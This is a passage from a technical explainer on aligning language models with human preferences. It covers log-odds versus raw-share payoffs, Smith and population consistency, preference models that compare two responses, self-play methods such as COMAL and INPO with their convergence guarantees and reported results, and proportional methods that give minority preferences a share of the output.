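Log-odds have no upper limit. A rise in a share from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, and so does a rise from 99% to about 99.3%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues question whether small gains near unanimity should count for so much. They also show that unbounded log-odds can cancel the KL penalty. If everyone prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite, so the best ΨPO policy gives y' zero probability, however large τ is.

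Limited data make this more likely. Suppose 80% of people prefer y to y', but developers have only three comparisons of the pair. There is about a 51% chance that all three favour y, which would make the estimated share 100%. DPO, fitted exactly to those comparisons, would never give y'. IPO's fit stays finite, and it would give y only 62% of the time if the reference policy and μ both gave the two responses equally often and τ = 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less affected than DPO because its reward models tend to underfit extreme preferences.

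The same weakness appears in the game. Suppose developers estimate the share for A over B from five comparisons and know the other two shares in the cycle exactly. A wins all five 59% of the time, and the estimated share is then 1. With raw shares, this error raises C's probability from 57% to 63%. With log-odds, C's probability approaches 1 as the estimated share does, so the policy ends up giving only C, even though 60% of people prefer B to C.

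This does not contradict the theorem on Smith consistency, because the theorem requires Ψ to be finite at every share. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers them only if no pair is unanimous. A developer can restore the guarantee by capping the estimated shares, for example at 1% and 99%. But the cap influences the policy, and the preferences provide no basis for choosing one cap over another. In the cycle with an estimate of 100% for A over B, the policy gives C 79% if the cap is 99% and 85% if it is 99.9%.

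### Pooling groups that agree

Raw shares also have an advantage when feedback is pooled. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) presents population consistency as a practical guarantee for evaluating AI agents with feedback from several groups of users. Groups will rarely agree exactly on a mixture, so the property is only a modest reason to prefer one payoff to another. Still, a developer who uses a different payoff should know that the guarantee may not hold.

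By the uniqueness theorem in the previous section, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency. A nonlinear payoff in the Smith-consistent family always preserves composition consistency. Clones have the same share against every outside response, so they receive the same payoff against it whatever Ψ is, and the contest among the clones is a smaller game of the same kind. If a nonlinear payoff leads to a rule other than maximal lotteries, the theorem suggests that this rule must violate population consistency.

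The theorem has other conditions, however, and not every payoff meets them. Brandl and Brandt require, among other things, that

- copying the whole electorate does not change the result;
- with one voter and two options, the rule does not insist on the option that the voter rejects;
- if many copies of an electorate plus one small group always yield the same single lottery, the electorate alone also allows that lottery;
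- whenever a rule allows several lotteries, some additional voter would leave only one.

Cubed margins, the earlier example of a payoff that loses population consistency, meet all of these conditions, so the theorem applies to them. A win-or-lose payoff breaks the third condition, because one extra voter can turn a tie into a full win. Log-odds are infinite in every election with a single voter, so they do not define a payoff there. The theorem therefore does not cover win-or-lose payoffs or log-odds, and both need a direct check.

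Here is a case in which log-odds fail. A group of 17 people ranks four responses:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Z, X, Y, W |
| 1 | W, Z, X, Y |
| 7 | W, Z, Y, X |
| 1 | Y, W, Z, X |

W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W, each by 9 to 8. W beats Z by 14 to 3, but Z beats X by 12 to 5 and Y by 11 to 6. With log-odds payoffs, W's win over Z gives 1.54, while Z's wins over X and Y give 0.88 and 0.61, a total of 1.48. A policy that outputs W, X and Y with probability one third each therefore slightly beats Z. It also ties with each of W, X and Y, and it is the only solution, so Z is never output.

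We now add two more groups of 17 with the same pattern, except that X takes W's place in the second group and Y takes it in the third, with the others rotating in the same order. The log-odds game gives the same policy for each group, and that policy never gives Z. In the combined population of 51, however, Z gets 3 votes against W from the first group, 11 from the second and 12 from the third, so it beats W by 26 to 25. It beats X and Y by the same margin. Z is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the policy for the combined population must always give Z.

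Cubed margins fail on the same rankings because they magnify W's 14-to-3 win even more. Raw shares do not fail on these rankings. In the first group they give W 5/17, Y 11/17 and Z 1/17, and in the other groups the same probabilities go to different responses. Because the groups' results differ, population consistency does not constrain the combined result.

Win-or-lose payoffs fail in the opposite way, by giving large majorities too little weight. Suppose each of three equal groups still has a cycle of W, X and Y with majorities of 52%. In each group, Z beats one of these responses with 70% and loses to the other two, which each have 52% against it. The response that Z beats is different in each group. If only wins and losses count, every group's policy again gives W, X and Y a third of the probability each and Z none. When the groups are combined, Z has 55% against each of the others and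 takes all the probability.

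## Training preference models and finding the equilibrium

A standard linear program could solve the game if someone could list every response and how often each is preferred to every other, but a language model has far too many possible responses. Developers instead use a preference model to estimate these preferences, and run an algorithm that improves the policy using only the policy's own samples.

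### Preference models that read both responses

The most direct preference model is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses. Munos and colleagues instructed theirs to act as an expert rater of summaries, showed it a text with two summaries, and used its score for a chosen output token as the log-odds that the first summary was better. Other designs add a small output layer. Training minimises the log loss on annotators' choices, as for a reward model, but the estimates need not come from the difference between separate scores for each response.

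The order of the two responses affects the estimate. A language model processes text from left to right, so it encodes the first response without information from the second. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that the estimates remain highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order in the training data.

This bias can remove the Smith guarantee. Suppose a preference model makes the odds of whichever response comes first 1.5 times too high. If two responses are evenly matched, the model gives each one a 60% chance of winning when it comes first, and these two estimates add up to 1.2. If the true split is 90 to 10, the model gives the stronger response 93% when it comes first and the weaker one 14% when it comes first, which add up to only 1.07. Smith consistency requires these two sums to be equal.

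In the previous section's example, three responses form a cycle of 90% majorities, and a fourth, y₄, loses to each of them by 49% to 51%. If training always lists the policy's own response first, y₄ appears to win at least 59% of the time against every rival. Each response in the cycle appears to win only 56% of the time against an even mixture of the three (the average of 60%, 93% and 14%). The biased game's only solution is therefore to answer y₄ every time, although a majority prefers each of the other three to y₄.

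Averaging both orders repairs this. Let P̂(y ≻ y') be the estimate with y listed first, and use

½ · [P̂(y ≻ y') + 1 − P̂(y' ≻ y)]

instead. The averaged estimates for the two orders always add up to 1, and a response always ties with itself. In the example, y₄ again gets 49% against each of the others, and the solution is an even mixture of the three responses in the cycle. Averaging doubles the number of evaluations. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same payoff on average without the extra evaluations, but adds noise. Neither method corrects a bias that is present in both orders, such as a preference for long answers.

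### Building the symmetry into the model

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues satisfies P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 by construction. It reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs several pairs of numbers (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on instead of one score. The log-odds of y over y' are

s(y ≻ y') = Σ λᵢ · [aᵢ(y) · bᵢ(y') − bᵢ(y) · aᵢ(y')],

where the weights λᵢ depend only on the prompt. Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to 1. With a single pair of numbers, λ = 1 and b = 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a(y) − a(y'), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

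A single pair is also enough for a cycle. If (a, b) is a point on a circle of radius 1, the bracket is the sine of the angle from y to y'. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then beat one another in a cycle, with 90% majorities if λ is about 2.54. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with enough pairs of numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds. Like a reward model, the general preference model needs only one evaluation per response, however many pairs of responses it compares. The implementation also scales each response's vector of numbers to a fixed length, which keeps the log-odds finite and avoids the trouble with near-unanimous preferences described in the previous section.

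Zhang and colleagues constructed a test set of cyclic preferences from a public dataset. The general preference model predicted every comparison in it correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model got between 50% and 63% right. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench item compares two responses, and a single pair cannot form a cycle, so these gains probably come from the general preference model's greater flexibility.

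### Why simple self-play goes in circles

Self-play preference optimization (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only one policy because the game is symmetric. The reward for each response is its average share against the policy's other samples, as in the earlier experiment with three colours. Reinforcement learning then makes higher-reward responses more likely.

The rewards change as the policy changes, since a response that beat last week's samples may lose to this week's. In its ideal form, the update is

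π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size and P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of y against the current policy. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights.

In a cycle, the rule overshoots. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 90%, and that the policy starts with 60% A. With η = 2.5, it develops as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
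| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 10 | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| 16 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

While the policy mostly answers A, C has the highest win rate, so the probability of C grows. Once C dominates, B has the highest win rate, and once B dominates, A does again, with each swing larger than the last.

A short calculation shows that smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not stop it. Let π* be the equilibrium, here an even split, and measure the policy's distance from it by KL(π* ‖ π_t). Taking logarithms of the update gives

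KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − η · P(π* ≻ π_t) + log Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses from π_t. In this cycle π* ties with every policy, so the middle term is η/2. The policy also wins exactly half the time against itself, and because the exponential function is convex, log Z_t is greater than η/2 unless all win rates are equal. Hence every round increases the distance, except at the equilibrium itself.

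The average of the policies behaves much better. Over rounds 0 to 15 in the example, it is 34% A, 38% B and 29% C. To see why, note that no probability can exceed 1, so a response cannot keep winning more than half the time without its growth stopping. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

P(y ≻ average policy) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π₁(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, both extra terms shrink like 1/√T. However, using the average policy means storing every version of the language model and picking one at random for each answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that this makes storage and use expensive. Developers normally deploy only the final version.

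The circling also appears in methods that replace reinforcement learning with a simpler loss. SPPO, for example, fits log(π/π_t) to η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] by least squares, which approximates the same update. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on a cycle where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. SPPO and repeated IPO both circled away from the equilibrium. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave one answer almost every time. The three-colour experiment settled, but its even samples and variety bonus counteract the spiral.

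### Pulling the policy back

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, damps the spiral by pulling the policy toward the reference policy in every round. It first forms a mixture,

π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then applies the self-play update to that mixture, using it as the opponent too:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

The mixing step multiplies the log-ratio log(π_t/π_ref) by 1 − ητ, up to a constant, so earlier overshoots fade instead of accumulating. The final policy then approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game, which penalises each player by τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is impractical, so Munos and colleagues approximate it by mixing next-token probabilities.

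Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) uses the same rule, except that the opponent is π_t instead of the mixture. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives this update when adapting the method to image generators. The formula contains an unknown normalising constant, which cancels when one compares two responses, so INPO can train on pairs, as IPO does. It requires only the preference model's choice between two sampled responses, not either response's win rate.

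INPO's final policy converges, but generally not to a maximal lottery. In the cycle that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested, the maximal lottery is 36% a, 27% b and 36% c. With their reference policy of 20% a, 50% b and 30% c, and τ = 0.1, the solution to the regularised game is about 27% a, 28% b and 45% c. A policy that always answers c beats this solution 53% of the time.

### COMAL moves the reference policy

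COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. This keeps the damping that regularisation provides but removes the permanent pull toward the starting model.

The solution π of each regularised game satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This resembles the self-play update, but the win rates are against the new policy π instead of the old one. The same calculation as before then gives

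KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Each round therefore brings the policy closer to the equilibrium by at least the distance it moved, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The policy can stop moving only when every response it might give has the same win rate against the policy itself. Of the methods compared on the test cycle, only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

Solving each regularised game exactly would take infinitely many steps, but Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that approximate solutions suffice if their errors shrink quickly enough. In practice, they run INPO for one pass through the prompts and then update the reference policy. Magnetic preference optimization similarly updates its reference policy, the "magnet", at fixed intervals.

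Two further methods anticipate the opponent's next move. Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the separate trial by extrapolating from the last two rounds:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

If a response's win rate is falling, this rule gives it less credit, which counters the overshoot.

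Multiplayer Nash preference optimization uses several opponents, typically earlier versions of the policy. It starts from the geometric mean of their distributions and raises the probability of responses with a high average win rate against them.

### What each method guarantees

The table compares these guarantees. A gap of δ means no rival wins more than 50% plus δ/2. The rates for SPPO, magnetic preference optimization, EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights come from *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

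| Method | What converges | Steps needed, up to constants and logarithms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | The average policy | 1/δ² | Accurate win rates |
| INPO | The final policy, to the regularised equilibrium | Error shrinks by a constant factor per step | Small steps and a fixed reference policy |
| Magnetic preference optimization | The final policy | 1/δ² | Each regularised game is nearly solved before the reference policy moves |
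| EGPO | The final policy | 1/δ | Regularisation weak enough for the chosen δ |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | The final policy | log(1/δ), after an initial phase | Some equilibrium uses every response |
| COMAL | The final policy | No general rate | Some equilibrium uses every response |
| Multiplayer Nash preference optimization | The average policy | 1/δ² | All players share one preference function |

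Wang and colleagues say that magnetic preference optimization converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. This rate holds within each regularised game, while the 1/δ² in the table applies to the original game. The guarantee for the multiplayer method adds little to SPPO's, because if all players start from the same policy and share one preference function, they stay identical and the update reduces to ordinary multiplicative weights.

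The assumption that some equilibrium uses every response is strong, although Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call their version mild. A maximal lottery gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every text, including pages of random characters. The assumption therefore fails on practically every real prompt. COMAL's inequality still holds, because it applies to any equilibrium within the starting policy's range. If there is a Condorcet winner, for example, the inequality implies that the winner's probability never falls. Only the proof that the policy eventually reaches the equilibrium needs the assumption.

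The fast rate of optimistic multiplicative weights also depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove a bound in which the speed is proportional to the cube of that probability. For an even lottery over 1,000 responses, the cube is one in a billion. They believe the bound is pessimistic. The method outperformed the alternatives in their tests on artificial games with 10 and 100 responses, but they lacked the computing resources to try it on a language model.

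All these results also assume that each update finds the best possible policy. Training a neural network does not guarantee this, because its loss can have many local minima.

### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Published tests mostly use small open models. The table gives the main results:

| Method and base model | Preference model in training | Final judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic preference optimization, Gemma 2B | A model that reads both responses | GPT-4o | 79.5% wins and 9.6% losses against the starting model |
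| Multiplayer Nash preference optimization, Gemma 2 9B | One reward model, ArmoRM | GPT-5-mini | 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 56.1% for INPO, 56.0% for SPPO and 54.4% for DPO |
| COMAL, Llama 3 8B | An equal mixture of two reward models | The same mixture | Beats repeated IPO 60.3% of the time, INPO 64.2% and DPO 78.6% |
| COMAL, Qwen2.5 7B | The same mixture | The same mixture | Beats repeated IPO 56.9% of the time, INPO 57.9% and DPO 79.5% |

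Wang and colleagues trained over three rounds of self-play on safety prompts from two public datasets. The win rate rose from 51.8% after the first round to 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, also ran three rounds, with new prompts in each. The multiplayer method led on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of one fixed model and corrects for length. Its lead was larger on Arena-Hard, a test with harder prompts, where it scored 52.3% against 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. A variant that used several reward models reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

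Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. In each round, the policy generated five answers per prompt, and training used the best and the worst. COMAL made three passes through the prompts. Its lead was less clear when GPT-4, rather than the two reward models used in training, judged the answers. With Llama 3, COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval against 50.6% for repeated IPO, but 41.3% against 43.8% on Arena-Hard. With Qwen2.5, repeated IPO was slightly ahead on both benchmarks. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues object that Arena-Hard measures success against a single fixed opponent, while COMAL is designed not to lose to any opponent. But if COMAL's advantage reflected a general improvement in quality, it should also have appeared on Arena-Hard.

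### Cycles or fresh data

Game-based training differs from ordinary DPO by dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption and by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's own answers. The COMAL experiments give a fairly clean estimate of the second effect. In the Llama 3 runs, ordinary IPO and repeated IPO each made one pass through the prompts. Ordinary IPO used answers from the starting model, while repeated IPO generated new answers and updated its reference policy after each sixth of the prompts. Repeated IPO beat ordinary IPO 79% of the time. Most of that gain must come from the fresh answers and the moving reference policy, because both methods used the same loss and repeated IPO is not guaranteed to converge when preferences form a cycle.

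COMAL's further 60% win rate over repeated IPO cannot come from resolving a Condorcet cycle on any prompt, because the judge in that experiment could not produce one. An equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry models with scores r₁ and r₂ prefers y to y' when

σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y')) + σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y')) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), this holds exactly when r₁(y) + r₂(y) is greater than r₁(y') + r₂(y'), so the majority always prefers the response with the higher total score. The mixture does not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but its preferences are never cyclic. Without ties, each prompt has a Condorcet winner, and ordinary RLHF would favour the same response if it used r₁ + r₂ as the reward. Unequal mixtures can produce cycles, as Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show with weights of 60% and 40%, but their main experiments used equal weights, so the better results probably come from more stable training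 over many rounds.

The same doubt applies to the multiplayer results. ArmoRM, which provides the training signal, gives each response a single score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle either. Wu and colleagues attribute their gains partly to better handling of non-transitive preferences, but using several past opponents is a likelier explanation.

Judges that read both responses could produce cycles. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used such a judge in a smaller experiment with Qwen2 1.5B. The best version of COMAL beat the best version of repeated IPO in 55.9% of comparisons, but beat the best version of INPO in only 51.3%. Wang and colleagues also trained with a judge of this kind, and compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent on the same number of prompts. The model trained with self-play won 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model, while the one trained against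 a fixed opponent won only 30.1%. They conclude that a policy can overfit to its opponent. This is good evidence for updating the opponent, but a fixed opponent soon becomes uninformative whether or not preferences are cyclic.

An older experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the preference model. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with two self-play methods. They ran each method with a Bradley–Terry reward model and with their general preference model, using two sizes of each model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. After three rounds, training with the general preference model gave higher raw win rates in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. It also led to answers that were 17% to 65% longer, and after correction for length, its win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Being able to represent cycles therefore brought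 no clear benefit in this experiment, though it may matter more on prompts where people's preferences are known to be cyclic.

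## Giving minority preferences a proportional share

Suppose that 51% of people prefer one answer to a prompt and 49% prefer another. These preferences contain no cycle, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them exactly. Yet reward training without a KL penalty gives the 51% answer all the probability because its score is slightly higher, and NLHF does the same because that answer is the Condorcet winner. If 2% of people switch to the other answer, both methods give that answer all the probability instead. Some researchers conclude that training should make an answer with 49% support appear about 49% of the time, rather than pick the majority's winner.

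### Matching the Bradley–Terry shares

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy preference matching if

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(y')),

and the sum runs over all responses. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry formula itself, so a 51 to 49 split produces a 51 to 49 policy. To reach it, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely, and maximise

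E[r(y) − log π(y)].

Since r(y) = log π*(y) + log Z, this objective equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. They also prove that any bonus with this effect must be −log π(y), apart from terms that do not change the optimum. The bonus's weight must be exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the 51% answer would appear 60% of the time.

The usual KL penalty fails because it also multiplies each response's probability by π_ref(y). If β = 1 and the reference policy gives the 51% answer nine times out of ten, the trained policy still gives it 90% of the time. Lopsided reference policies are common because every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a long answer usually has a far lower probability than a short one.

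In practice, the new objective's bonus favours spreading probability over gibberish, which makes up most possible strings of text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with this objective, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) was 2,344, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. They therefore apply the bonus only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. In theory, the responses above the threshold still get probabilities in the right proportions to each other.

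They measured the remaining mismatch by sampling two answers per prompt and computing the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's. The new objective reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A policy that always gave the more popular answer in a 51 to 49 split would score 0.67, so neither model came close to matching the reward model's split. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long.

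Preference matching is sensitive to duplicates too. If the 49% answer appears in two identical copies, each copy keeps its score, so together they get 66% of the probability and the majority's answer falls to 34%.

### Why no payoff can do the same

Shi and colleagues showed that no smooth payoff can, by itself, make a game between two policies reach the matching policy. Condorcet-consistent payoffs fail because they put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, and a theorem in the paper rules out the other smooth payoffs.

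Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer response i to response j equal π*ᵢ/π*ⱼ, the ratio of their target probabilities. When the players give different responses, any payoff based on the preference share is therefore a function f of this ratio. When they give the same response, let the payoff be a constant C. The theorem is that no smooth f and constant C, chosen without knowing the target π* or the number of responses n, make π* the only solution for every target that gives each response a nonzero probability.

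The proof has three steps:

1. If π* is the only solution, the opponent must do equally well with every reply. Otherwise the first player could change π* slightly without losing anything.
2. This must hold for every target, so it must survive moving a little probability from one response to another. Comparing the effect on different replies shows that f(x) + x·f'(x) is constant, which means that f(x) = a/x + b for some numbers a and b.
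3. With this f, the first player's average payoff against reply j is b + [C + (n − 1)a − b]·π*ⱼ. It is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a. Then f depends on n, unless a = 0, in which case all payoffs are equal and every policy is a solution.

(A logarithmic term in f, as in the log-odds payoff, could also pass the second step, but the third rules it out.)

If n is known, a = −1, b = 0 and C = n − 1 work. The first player receives n − 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, and otherwise loses an amount equal to the odds in favour of the opponent's response. In the 51 to 49 example, the first player receives 1 for a match, loses 49/51 for giving the 51% answer against the 49% answer, and loses 51/49 for the reverse. A player who gives the two answers 51% and 49% of the time therefore averages exactly zero against either response. But for a language model, n is extremely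 large and unknown.

The theorem covers only games without regularisation. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the game with log-odds payoffs reduces to maximising the reward. Adding the bonus −log π(y) then turns the first player's problem into the one that Xiao and colleagues solve, so the matching policy solves the game. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could succeed, and what "matching" should mean when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

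### What pairwise data reveal about group sizes

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define a target that does not need the Bradley–Terry model. They group people by their favourite response and write wᵢ for the share whose favourite is yᵢ. The rule that picks a random person and adopts their favourite gives each yᵢ a probability of exactly wᵢ, but pairwise data do not determine these shares. Consider two populations:

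| Population | Rankings | Favourites |
|---|---|---|
| First | One third each: y₁, y₂, y₃; y₂, y₁, y₃; y₃, y₁, y₂ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | Two thirds: y₁, y₂, y₃; one third: y₃, y₂, y₁ | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃. No method that uses only these shares can tell the populations apart, although y₂ is the favourite of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

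The data do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is yᵢ prefers it to each rival, so wᵢ cannot exceed

uᵢ = the smallest share that yᵢ wins against any rival.

Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a probability proportional to uᵢ. In both populations the limits uᵢ are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each group's favorite response gets a probability of at least three quarters of the group's share, but the policy sometimes gives y₂ to a population in which nobody likes it best.

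Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms, provided that everyone has a strict ranking:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers y to y', then y is at least as probable as y'.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least α·wᵢ, for some α above zero that may depend on the population.
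- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, a group with share wᵢ can raise its favourite's probability to at most γ₁wᵢ + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1.

Unpenalised RLHF and NLHF fail the last two. For the new method, α is 1 divided by the sum of the limits uᵢ, so developers can compute the guarantee from the data. With two responses, the limits add up to 1 and the policy is exactly proportional. With many closely matched responses, the guarantee is weak, but no other method could do much better. If all M responses tie, any policy gives some response a probability of at most 1/M, yet half the population might rank that response first. No method can therefore guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share.

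Kim and colleagues illustrate the limit on manipulation with an example. Suppose 30% of people rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, 45% rank them y₂, y₁, y₃, and 25% rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The Borda count selects y₁. If the 45% group falsely ranks y₃ above y₁, y₂ wins instead, so the probability of selecting y₂ rises from zero to one. Under the new method, the same lie raises that probability only from 36% to 45%, which is the group's true share. The worst-case guarantee is much looser. It limits the probability to (1 + wᵢ)/2, where wᵢ is the group's share, or 72.5% for this group.

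The five voters from earlier sections, three of whom put blue first and two red, show how far the approaches differ:

| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Preference matching on the fitted scores | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Only the last row reproduces the voters' favourites. Preference matching puts red above blue because red has the higher fitted score, and it gives green 11% although everyone prefers red to green. But Kim and colleagues' method still has the problem with duplicates. A copy of the 49% answer has nearly the same limit as the original, so the majority's answer again falls to about 34%.

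### Giving up the Condorcet winner

When people split 51 to 49 between two answers, a Condorcet-consistent method gives the 49% answer no probability, so no method can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and population-proportional alignment. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise in which π(yᵢ) is proportional to uᵢ · exp(βuᵢ), where β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Setting β = 0 gives the original method. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit uᵢ. This is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, because only a Condorcet winner can have a limit above one half.

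The compromise does not guarantee Smith consistency. Suppose three responses form a cycle of 60% majorities, and a fourth loses to each of them 49% to 51%. The limits are 0.40 for the first three and 0.49 for the fourth, so a large β makes the policy always give the fourth.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF beat a uniformly random choice 78% of the time and NLHF did so 77% of the time, but both gave at least one group none of its share. The new method with β = 0 beat the random choice only 60% of the time but gave every group at least 49% of its share. The limits uᵢ averaged 0.19, while the true shares must average 0.05, so pairwise data gave only a rough estimate of the group sizes. Misreporting by one group raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the new method with β = 1.

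Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. In the table, the win rate is against the model before training, and the lowest ratio is the smallest π(yᵢ)/wᵢ across all groups.

| Task | Win rate, β = 0 | Win rate, DPO | Lowest ratio, β = 0 | Lowest ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite among ten colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
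| Friendly or unfriendly answers | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The last two tasks had only two groups, with 80% and 20% of the population, so in theory the ratio should have been 1. Part of the shortfall may come from measurement, because GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited. Even so, the language-model results support proportionality much less strongly than the film test.

### Ensembles of reward models

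Developers can also use several reward models that score the same responses differently. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a weighted set of reward models, each with its own policy. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y', the total weight of the reward models that score y above y' equals P(y ≻ y'). If 60% of people prefer y to y', reward models with 60% of the total weight should score y higher.

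Each reward model has a consistent ranking, but the set can reproduce a cycle. For example, three equally weighted reward models, one with Ana's ranking, one with Bob's and one with Carla's, match every majority preference among the three people. The method needs no information about who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

A small set of reward functions can come close to calibration. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. For any pair, the expected squared error is P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions suffice for a typical error of 10 percentage points. Developers cannot do this because they never observe the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact preference shares.

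They therefore build the set step by step. They train the first reward model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response, which requires several labels per pair. They train each further model on the errors that remain, then readjust all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models based on Llama 3 8B had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single ranking could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

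Beating a single ranking in that comparison is easier than it seems. If a majority of size p prefers one response, a single ranking has a squared error of at least (1 − p)². Two reward models with opposite rankings and equal weights always predict an even split, so their error is (p − 1/2)². This pair is useless for predicting which response most people prefer, but its average error is lower than any single ranking's whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63%, 74%, 76% and 84% in the four datasets, so only the last two provide a real test.

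Calibration on pairs also does not determine people's favourites. In the earlier example of two populations with identical pairwise shares, a set that copies either population is perfectly calibrated for both. Sampling from the set that copies the first population gives y₂ a third of the time, while sampling from the set that copies the second never does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that recovering favourites would require richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best of several responses.

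A calibrated set may include a reward model that most people would find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose when people disagree a lot. Suppose that even the best reward model disagrees with a random person on 16% of comparisons, and developers want to be sure of removing at most a quarter of the total weight. Under the theorem, they can remove only models that disagree with people on more than 80% of comparisons.

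### When most people reject the sampled answer

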